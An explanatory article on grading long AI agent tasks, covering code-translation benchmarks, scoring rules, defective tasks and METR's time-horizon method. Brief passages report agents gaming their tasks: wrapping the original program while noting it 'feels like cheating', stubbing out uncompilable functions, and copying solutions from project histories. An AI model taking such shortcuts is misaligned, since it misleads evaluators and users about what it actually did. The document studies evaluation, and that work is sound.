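# Evaluating long tasks done by AI agents, and grading agents more capable than their graders

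## What is graded when an AI agent works for hours or days?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a set of files. Older tests of language models scored the answer to a question. An agent reads files, runs commands, checks the results and chooses its next step, sometimes thousands of times, and may produce a program that would have taken a skilled person weeks to write. Developers and outside researchers test agents on such work to learn what they can do and whether they are fit to release. A person or a program has to score the work, which gets harder as tasks get longer and as agents become better at them than their graders.

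### One task, from instruction to score

Translating a program into another programming language is a convenient example because everyone agrees that the new version should do exactly what the old one did. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the code-modernisation company Modelcode AI, sets agents this task for 21 open-source programs. One is tokei, a Rust tool of about 10,000 lines that reports statistics about source code, and the agent has to rebuild it in Go.

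The agent starts with a written instruction that lists the folder with the original program's source code, an empty folder for the new version, and the exact commands that will build and run the result. The new version must be a drop-in replacement, with the same options, error messages and output, including the spaces. It may not call the original program or import a library that already does the job.

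The environment is whatever the agent can observe and change during the run, here an isolated workspace with compilers for both languages. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and limits. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 averaged 30.4% in OpenAI's own harness and 43.0% in an open-source one, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. The agent works alone until it declares itself finished or four hours run out. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every message, piece of reasoning, tool call and result.

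The grader can be a program, a human expert or another AI model. For tokei, it is a program that builds the new version, copies in 196 tests that the agent never saw, and reports the percentage that pass. The tests interact with the software only through the command line, so they also run against the Rust original, which had to pass all of them before the task went into the benchmark.

One of the four agents in the study translated tokei into 3,241 lines of Go and scored 3.6%. The other three scored between 87% and 100%. The low-scoring translation was otherwise competent, but a single off-by-one error in the line counting made 96% of the tests fail.

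### What the grader can look at

The 3.6% figure is correct for how the program behaves but close to useless as a description of the work. Someone who had read the code would have formed a very different impression, so the grade depends a good deal on which part of a run the grader looks at.

The final files show how much of the original program the agent covered and whether it translated anything at all, but they are a poor guide to how the translated program behaves. A reader can easily miss a one-character error, even in tokei, one of the smaller programs in the set.

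Test results have the opposite weakness, because they measure how a program behaves but not how the agent produced it. In an early trial with ten programs, before the instruction banned shortcuts, Li and colleagues saw one agent reach a 99.5% pass rate. The agent had translated only three of the programs. For five others it had written a thin wrapper that called the original program, and for the remaining two it had used outside libraries or copied in existing projects. A competing agent attempted nine real translations and scored lower, because real translations have bugs. The team reports that the ban ended the shortcuts.

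A grader could also take snapshots of the workspace during the run. Snapshots can show when a mistake was made and how much of the work in a failed run was sound. But long projects can look like failures partway through. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.) When the agents had translated all 1,448 files, nothing ran, and the compiler soon listed about 16,000 errors. A grader judging by a snapshot taken then would have failed the project, but the whole test suite passed eight days later.

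Graders can also examine the trajectory. In the RepoMod trial it exposed the wrappers, because the agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that running the existing program "feels like cheating" a few lines before it did so. But a trajectory holds the agent's account of events, which can be wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saved a list of files to disk, saw an empty screen because the output had gone into a file, and reported that there were no files. Each step reads sensibly even though the conclusion is false. Graders can score the result, which researchers call outcome grading, or the steps, which they call process grading, and both choices have drawbacks.

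### Why length makes this harder

Researchers define the length of a task in different ways. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. It distinguishes this from how much text a model can attend to at once and whether a system remembers anything between sessions, two properties that the literature often confuses with horizon. Other researchers measure length by the time a skilled person would need, as in the "time horizon" figures in the news.

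The usual argument about task length is that small error rates compound. If a task needs *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any one failure ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 69-step task succeeds about half the time. At 99.9%, a task can have about 690 steps and still succeed half the time. An improvement that would hardly show on a test of single steps therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

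Real runs break the independence assumption in two ways. One is that agents can notice and repair their errors. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step catches and fixes nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to about 90%. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran one agent five times in a row on the same workspace, each time in a fresh session and with the tests still hidden. On tokei, the score rose from 7.6% to 96.4% because a later session found the critical bug. Extra sessions helped much less when work was missing rather than faulty. On taskwarrior, a task manager with more than 50 commands, agents typically built only ten or twelve of them, and four further sessions raised the score from 19.9% to 21.1%.

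Errors also cluster. Wang and colleagues describe a database agent that leaves out a filter for deleted records in an early table, which makes every figure computed from that table too high. When errors cluster, fewer runs contain an error than the formula predicts, but the runs that do contain more of them. A grader therefore learns rather little about the state of the finished work by counting the mistakes in a trajectory.

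Mistakes in long work can also go unnoticed until late. Bun's test suite makes over a million individual checks, and the Rust version passed on every platform before Sumner merged it. Afterwards, 19 regressions were found, all since fixed. One was a placeholder number that the agent had marked in a comment as temporary until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. It cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached but the tests evidently didn't.

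As tasks get longer, instructions cover less of what the agent has to decide. When Sumner's agents were told to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stubs, which satisfied the instruction as worded. The agents stopped doing this after he reworded the reviewers' instructions, but he was watching the output for most of the eleven days. In a test, nobody intervenes, so the grader has to decide afterwards whether a result like this counts as a failure of the agent or of the instruction.

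Long tasks can also be expensive to run and slow to review. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI built with the evaluation group METR, agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. One run on one of its largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. The Bun rewrite cost about $165,000 at list prices, and repeating it to find out whether the first result was luck would cost the same again. The rewrite added just over a million lines, which would take a reviewer about a working year to read at 500 lines an hour. Sumner read a good deal of the code himself, and for the rest he checked that the AI reviewers were catching the problems they should.

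### An experiment that varies length on purpose

Scores fall as tasks grow. In RepoMod-Bench, the average score was 91.3% for programs under 10,000 lines, 66.9% for those up to 50,000 and 15.3% for those above that. But the large programs differ from the small ones in more than size. The largest, a 211,000-line calculator, needs an engine for symbolic mathematics, and an agent that cannot write one will fail however well it keeps track of a long task.

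Wang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by lengthening short tasks in four domains (websites, operating-system commands, databases, and a simulated pair of robot arms). One method adds steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. The other joins independent tasks into one request, such as summarising customers' opinions of a product and also looking up the cost of two past orders. Each longer set of tasks contains the shorter set, so that a drop in the score reflects the added length and not a change of subject. Two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, produced 3,132 trajectories, 1,995 of which failed.

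As tasks got longer, success rates held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came at very different lengths, almost at once on websites and later for operating systems and databases. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini went from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. If each level had added one more independent subtask of the same difficulty, its success rate would have fallen only to roughly 86%, 79% and 74%. Joining subtasks evidently creates extra work, such as putting down the first cube before reaching for the second, which the team describes agents failing to do. The robot agents also had to write out a plan that the simulator executed, which left them little opportunity to correct mistakes.

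To learn why runs failed, the team had an AI model assign failures to seven types:

- a change or fault in the environment that the agent mishandled;
- a misread or ill-defined instruction;
- a false assumption;
- a planning error;
- forgetting an earlier constraint that was still in the record;
- losing information that no longer fitted in memory;
- an accumulation of earlier mistakes.

Planning errors were the most common type for both models, accounting for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude-4-Sonnet's. The second most common was losing information for GPT-5-mini (18.3%) and mishandling the environment for Claude-4-Sonnet (32.5%). Accumulated mistakes, the type closest to the compounding argument, made up only 0.1% of failures in the operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. The labelling may explain this. In its worked examples, the team labelled each failure by the nearest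 cause at the point where the run went wrong, and a mistake that grew over fifty steps also began as another type of error.

The shape of the decline is more trustworthy than the breakdown of its causes. The team checked the AI judge against one person's labels on only 40 trajectories. The judge and that person agreed closely, scoring 0.84 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but two human experts scored only 0.61 with each other. The charts divide failures by domain and model, not by task length, so they give little support to the paper's claim that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Some captions also name different models from those in the text. The decline itself is somewhat uncertain because the web and operating-system tasks were included only if GPT-5-mini had solved them in a baseline run, and some of those successes will have been lucky. Both models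 are also old by now, and the lengths at which agents break down have surely changed since. MirrorCode's developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% on their benchmark and managed only simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

### Length and the competence gap

The problems discussed so far come from the length of the task. Grading can also be hard because the grader knows less about the work than the agent does. This competence gap is a separate problem, although the two often occur together.

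MirrorCode's tasks are long, but the grader doesn't need to be as capable as the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Grading took no knowledge of bioinformatics because the tests compare the new program's output with the original's. The best versions matched on 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI cannot rule out that the model recalled some of gotree's public source code from its training, which would make the score weaker evidence of the model's skill but wouldn't affect whether the outputs match.

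A grader who knows less than the agent can miss a mistake even in short work. One of the bugs that Sumner prints from the Bun rewrite sits in about ten lines of code, which pass a block of memory to a library to be closed. The library closes it a moment later, but by then Rust has already released the memory, as it does automatically at the end of such a passage. The library therefore works on memory that has already been released, and then releases it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible. A reviewer who did not know that the closing happens late could approve those ten lines even after studying them for a week.

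A second instance of Claude caught the bug after receiving only the changed lines and an instruction to assume that they were wrong. This is a small example of scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to keep supervision accurate when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. Sumner shows three such catches. It is harder to say how many similar bugs both instances missed, though the 19 regressions are a lower bound on what got past them.

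Graders can partly make up for the length of a task by paying for more runs, more tests and more hours of reading, but these help little when a reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge. A software port is easier to grade than new research because the grader can compare it with the original. With new research, the grader may face a million lines' worth of work and not know enough to judge any ten of them.

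## How is a long task built and scored?

Most professional work, unlike a software port, has no original for a grader to check the result against. Benchmark builders have to find a suitable job, build an environment where an agent can do it, and work out how a program or a person will tell good results from bad.

### From a finished job to a test

Jobs that somebody has already done are a good source of realistic work. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked professionals in 55 fields to submit projects that had taken them days or weeks. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, does not want projects that are too small, such as applying a colour filter to a video, or that lack a checkable result, such as designing a role-playing game with monsters. Rebuilding an existing game is acceptable, because a program can feed both versions the same inputs and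 compare what happens. A good deal of professional work is more like designing a game than rebuilding one, so requiring a checkable result limits what a benchmark can include.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of desktop computer work, relied much less on practitioners. Interviews with them produced good tasks but cost too much to do at scale, and language models generated shallow tasks that strung together unrelated operations. About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who studied each field through video tutorials, documentation and the software itself. The tasks' realism depends on how much of a profession the annotators could learn that way.

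The next step is to write the instruction. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent is told to file an expense claim on a company's reimbursement site. It has to take the account codes from a guide, the amounts from receipts in an email inbox, the charges from a bank's website and the employee's personal details from an earlier claim. An instruction can fairly leave out information that the agent can find elsewhere, but the task is defective if the grader requires something that nobody could have worked out. If the records are incomplete or contradict each other, the agent can ask a simulated user, an AI model that answers only from a fixed set of facts.

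Every agent also has to start from the same state. A live bank or email site can't guarantee that, because its layout changes, it may block automated visitors, and nobody can return an inbox to an earlier state. The lab therefore built its own versions of 31 websites, which it can reset to a fixed state. It can also change what the agent should do by sending it an email halfway through the expense claim. In Agents' Last Exam, the agent works on a virtual machine with separate folders for inputs, software and outputs. A fourth folder, hidden from the agent, holds the reference answers.

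The grader then compares the agent's output with the reference. For some tasks it checks exact values, and for others it allows a tolerance or measures the distance between two three-dimensional shapes. Sun and colleagues send back any task whose only proposed grader is an AI model asked whether the result looks right. When a video or rendered scene can't be graded any other way, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and a program turns the answers into a score. In OSWorld 2.0, AI judgement contributes 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task.

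Somebody who did not write the task should then try to solve it. Two annotators complete each OSWorld 2.0 task and check that the instruction and the environment contain everything they need. (The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.) For *AgencyBench*, a set of 138 tasks mostly in software development and research, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had four experts review every task and kept only those on which all four agreed. Such a review can catch vague wording, but someone who does the task is more likely to notice a missing file.

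The grader needs testing too. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 46 tasks that agents do entirely through text commands, requires each reference solution to get full marks. This shows that the grader can recognise one good solution, but it must also reject bad solutions and accept good ones that its author did not think of. In an example from XLANG Lab, a task asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route. The lab looks for such gaps by inspecting graders by hand, running hostile tests written by coding agents, and reading the trajectories of strong agents. It also looks for checks that penalise harmless formatting differences.

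Finally, the builders have to keep the tasks out of training data. If a model has seen a task or its solution during training, a high score may reflect memory, which researchers call contamination. Sun and colleagues published only 150 of their 1,490 task instances and plan to rotate private ones into the public set over time. The other three teams released their benchmarks openly. Li, Li and colleagues give most of the marks for hidden tests that generate new inputs, with renamed fields, missing values or rotated images, so an agent gains little by copying the expected output of the visible examples. Keeping tasks private also prevents outside researchers from checking the grader for faults.

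### One run under three scoring rules

Suppose a task has ten equally weighted subtasks and an agent completes eight. One of the two it misses is a required file, say the receipt without which the accounts department will not pay the claim. A second agent also completes eight but includes the receipt and misses two minor items. Three common scoring rules treat these runs differently:

| Scoring rule | Receipt missing | Two minor items missing |
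|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hard requirements first, then partial credit | 0 | 0.8 |

An all-or-nothing score hides how far an agent got. Both agents receive the same 0 as one that never opened the reimbursement site. This matters on hard benchmarks. Li, Li and colleagues ran 17 models on their 46 tasks, and ten never got a perfect score. Kimi K2.6 was one of the ten, though its best run scored 0.94 out of 1. Of the 782 runs, 241 scored below 0.05 and 223 scored 0.5 or higher.

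Partial credit hides whether the result is any use. In the same benchmark the score for a task is

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

where each r is the score on one of K subtasks, from 0 to 1, and each w is its weight. With ten equal weights and eight complete subtasks, R is 0.8, whether or not the receipt is there. R also depends on how the author divided the work. If the author had split two of the completed subtasks into three parts each, the same run would have completed 12 of 14 and scored 0.86.

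Checking hard requirements first is the only one of the three rules that separates the two runs. Its score still doesn't show that the first agent completed eight subtasks. It also relies on the task author to choose the right requirements, because a good run gets no credit if a requirement is mistaken or its check is too strict.

Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, tested whether grading programs respond properly to one serious error. At Scale AI, a company that produces tasks for training agents, they had used coding models to write 603 grading programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. They then changed the most important number in the deliverables of each of 38 tasks, an error that would make the document worthless in real life. None of the 38 graders failed the altered document. Thirteen lowered the score, but by only 0.4% to 10.7%,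 because the number was one item among many. Making that number a hard requirement would have fixed those thirteen. The other 25 still gave a perfect score, so they had no check that responded to the number, and no scoring rule can make up for a missing check. The graders came from Scale's own pipeline, so the experiment doesn't give an error rate for published benchmarks. But altering one number takes little work, and any benchmark team could run the same test.

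### What the benchmarks report

The four benchmarks would score the run with the missing receipt differently. Agents' Last Exam most often checks hard requirements first. In a task that programs a cutting machine, for instance, the grader measures the accuracy of the shape only if the tool doesn't collide with anything. Under this rule, the run would score 0. OSWorld 2.0 averages 27 checkpoints per task. Epoch AI explains in its notes on the benchmark that a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, and that the leaderboard gives the partial score separately. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench counts a task as solved at 0.95 or above, so the run would fail but still count as 0.8 in the model's average.

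In AgencyBench, a grader scores each task against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the agent passes with 60% or more. Below 60%, a simulated user tells the agent which criteria it failed and why, and the agent tries again. The score therefore partly measures how well an agent corrects its work after feedback.

The leading scores below for Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0 come from leaderboards published by the data company Snorkel AI, in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* and on the company's OSWorld 2.0 page. The scores for the other two benchmarks come from the original papers.

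| Benchmark | Tasks scored | Leading model | Full completion | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | Grok 4.5 | 19.6% (28.3% at the 0.95 threshold) | 51% |
| AgencyBench | 138 | GPT-5.2 | – | 56.5% |

GPT-5.2's 56.5% on AgencyBench is an average score, so the closest comparison on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench is Grok 4.5's 51%, not the 28.3%. GPT-5.2 is also an old model by now.

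An average score does not determine the completion rate, even within one benchmark. In the first OSWorld 2.0 results, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The average also includes completed tasks, so it overstates progress on the unfinished ones. If Claude Opus 5 gets full marks on 44.3% of tasks and averages 77.7% overall, its average on the remaining tasks is (77.7 − 44.3) / (100 − 44.3), or about 60%. The same calculation gives 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, the leader when the benchmark came out. Agents now complete more of these tasks and get further on the ones they don't complete.

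This can make published figures easy to misread. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0. Both are partial scores reported by the developers. OpenAI ran Astra on an offline subset of the tasks, and Anthropic ran Fable with modified tasks and grading. Fable's full-completion score in the same run was 41.7%, which is lower than Opus 5's 44.3%, even though both partial scores are much higher.

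Agents have improved quickly on these benchmarks. In the first results for Agents' Last Exam, from June 2026, the best agent completed 24.0% of the tasks, and no agent completed more than one of the 38 hardest.

### How tasks turn out to be defective

Carefully checked benchmarks can still contain broken tasks. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from problems reported on the software-sharing site GitHub and its tests from the changes that fixed them. OpenAI had people check a subset by hand and released it in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Eighteen months later, the company stopped using the subset and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that o3, one of its earlier models, did not consistently solve, and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them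 (59.4%). Those 82 make up about one in six of the subset's 500 problems.

Tests taken from a real project tend to fit one particular solution. If the maintainers' fix added a function with a certain name, their tests may call it by that name, and an agent that solves the problem under a different name will fail. Contamination makes this worse, because a model that has memorised the fix also knows the name and passes tests that a correct solution with a different name would fail. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI found that models from three developers, including its own, had memorised some of the original fixes.

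OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too, judged about 30% of its tasks broken, and withdrew the recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict, some too vague and some misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

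The best model reached 80.3%, but honest scores would stop at about 70% if no honest solution could pass a broken task. Some broken tasks must therefore have been passable, perhaps because a model could guess what a vague instruction meant, or because it knew or found the answer. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people use, and The Decoder noted that a contaminated test can make OpenAI's rivals look better. Still, OpenAI had selected SWE-bench Verified itself, so criticising it meant admitting that its earlier checks had missed a lot.

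Tasks written by experts also contain errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

Shi and colleagues found faults in OSWorld 2.0 too, despite XLANG Lab's audits. In one task, the agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files, but the grader makes a single comparison with a reference file. One of the strongest models scored 0 on it while two weaker ones scored 1. The grader may be at fault, but strong models do sometimes fail where weaker ones succeed, and a single 0 doesn't show which happened. Another task's grader is more clearly at fault, because an agent that successfully schedules a meeting can get 0 for a minor formatting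 variation or a small difference in timing.

### Why strict graders hurt strong models most

Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a share *f* of correct solutions and never accepts an incorrect one. A model that solves a share *c* of the tasks will score *c*(1 − *f*), which is too low by *cf*. If *f* is 10%, a model that solves 20% of the tasks loses two percentage points, and a model that solves 90% loses nine.

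The recorded failures become even more misleading. The weaker model appears to fail 82% of the tasks, and grading errors account for two of those 82 points. The stronger model appears to fail 19%, and grading errors account for nine of those points. Someone who studies the stronger model's recorded failures to learn what it can't do will be looking at successes in nearly half the cases.

A lenient grader has the opposite effect and helps weak models most, because they produce more bad solutions. Suppose the grader also has a false pass rate of 10%, meaning it accepts one bad solution in ten. The weaker model now scores 26% and the stronger one 82%. The real difference is 70 points, but the benchmark shows 56.

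The calculation assumes that *f* is the same for every model, which probably makes the grader look more accurate than it is. Strong agents seem more likely to find a valid route that the task's author did not foresee, and a check written for the author's route will reject it.

Defective tasks make up a growing share of failures as models improve, because models eventually solve the sound tasks but keep failing the ones that reject correct work. Auditors can therefore find many flaws by examining problems that a good model keeps failing, as OpenAI did with o3. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it examined this way, which should not be taken as the rate for the whole benchmark. Defective tasks can also make scores level off when models have mastered nearly everything the benchmark can measure.

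### What the revised benchmarks changed

Some teams have repaired their tasks. In January, METR (2026) revised the suite behind its time-horizon estimates. It removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and updated 53, a combined 40% of the original suite, and added 73 new tasks. Of the 53 updates, 40 changed the task's definition and 26 changed the estimate of how long a person would need; 13 did both.

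Experts in each field audited APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of professional work, three times (Mercor, 2026). In two audits they checked that every task had a single, well-specified answer, and in the third they checked that the files contained the information needed to reach it. Mercor also replaced the AI grader with one that gives no credit for "scattergunning", in which an agent offers many answers so that one might match the rubric. The agents' instructions now forbid this too. Clearer tasks should reduce how much correct work the grader rejects, but stricter grading may increase it, for instance when an agent has good reason to mention an alternative.

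Revisions also make old and new scores hard to compare. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the first version of *Agents' Last Exam* lists 147 public tasks, while version 1.1 has 122. Between the two versions, Claude Opus 5.5's full-completion rate rose from 38.2% to 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 34.2% to 42.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate barely changed, from 30.6% on the first version, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), to 30.3% on the new one at a slightly different effort setting. Astra completed about 50 tasks both times, so its higher percentage comes mostly from the shorter list. If the missing tasks were defective, 42.6% is the better estimate of what Astra can do, but if they were merely hard, the new version is an easier exam.

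## What does a time horizon measure?

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability in hours of skilled human work. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This unit is understandable to someone who has never seen the tasks, whereas a score of 43% means something different on every benchmark, and even on two versions of the same one. METR introduced the measure in 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known illustrations of AI progress. Much of the debate about the chart is over what those hours represent.

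### From timed tasks to a horizon

The method starts with tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and take people between one minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then convert it. Seven more come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script from their names. The team added these short tasks so that it could also measure models from before 2023.

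Skilled people then make timed attempts at the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

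Next, METR runs each model several times on every task (about eight times in the original study, six in its current procedure) and records each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, a run counts as a success when it reaches a human standard, which on the RE-Bench tasks is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated, because counting those as successes would lengthen the horizon.

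METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and β are numbers chosen to fit the model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from five minutes to ten changes the exponent by the same amount as going from five hours to ten.

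The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. For an agent with *h* = 240 minutes and β = 0.5, the difference is 1.386 / 0.5 = 2.77 doublings. Halving 240 minutes 2.77 times gives about 35 minutes, so an agent that completes four-hour tasks half the time is 80% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so their curves were a little steeper than the one in this example.

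Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people. They are often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone, which METR corrects in the questions and answers on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new estimates. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and they can also run for days without finishing anything. When Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, it worked for 14 hours on what Epoch AI believes would have taken an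 engineer weeks.

A long task also has to be one piece of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split up the problems and finish in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

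A 50% time horizon describes how many tasks of a given length an agent can do at least as much as how reliably it does any one of them. It does not mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR gives figures for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the remaining third.

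### A model with a constant failure rate

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain why. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a model that does offer an explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive substance halves over each half-life:

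P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the compounding argument again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. The 80% horizon is now *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For the agent with a four-hour horizon it is 77 minutes, more than twice the 35 minutes that the first curve gave. The two curves cross at the horizon and separate on both sides of it:

| Task length | METR's curve (β = 0.5) | Constant failure rate |
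|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 73% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 27% | 6% |

The measured 80% horizons are 0.17 to 0.25 times as long as the 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them 0.32 times as long. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than they would if all tasks shared one constant failure rate. But tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, as GPT-5's results show. If each task had its own constant failure rate, the easy tasks would raise the average success rate at long lengths and the hard ones would lower it at short lengths, producing a flatter curve like METR's. So Ord's explanation could be right for individual tasks even though it doesn't fit the average.

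The choice between the two forms makes little practical difference near the middle of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of programming and mathematics puzzles, fitted both forms to the same results. Both forms gave similar horizons and ranked the models in much the same order. The choice matters more for identifying tasks that an agent will almost never fail. At a 99% success rate, the example agent's horizon is about 25 seconds on METR's curve and three and a half minutes on Ord's.

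### Whose hours?

Critics have attacked the human times more than any other part of the method. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's results depend on the times of an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its researchers' peers. He also makes a separate objection, that the tasks are contrived. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

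The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The sample for each task is small. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts per task at about four, and not all of them succeed. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, and 286 succeeded.

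Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, so a task that three people fail and a fourth completes in one hour is recorded as a one-hour task. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed attempts and got horizons 28% to 47% longer.

METR suspects an error in the opposite direction. Its contractors lack the background an employee would have, so they probably take longer than a professional doing similar work in an ordinary week. Kwa and colleagues tested this on problems in METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates matched the rates predicted from the contractors' times. By those ratios, a two-hour horizon corresponds to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task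 as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Errors like these matter much less for the trend. If every recorded length is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the time it takes for horizons to double stays the same. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their line more than any single horizon, because a suite that happens to contain unusually easy tasks will lengthen all the models' horizons together.

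ErnestScribbler's results support this. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

The trend could be wrong if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler mentions that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, and METR's public data can't rule this out. Suppose the one-hour tasks have the right length but the eight-hour tasks would take a typical professional 16 hours. If the measured horizon grew from one hour to eight, the true horizon would have doubled four times instead of three, and the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the published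 one.

Kwa and colleagues may have found a bias of this kind in another benchmark. Task lengths in SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long a maintainer would need. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks over the same period. They suggest the estimates may be too low for the easier problems in particular, which would make progress look faster than it was.

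Witkin's objection is therefore a good reason not to say that an agent can do twelve hours of a professional's work. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that horizons on these tasks have grown exponentially, because a bias would have to vary a lot with task length to create that growth.

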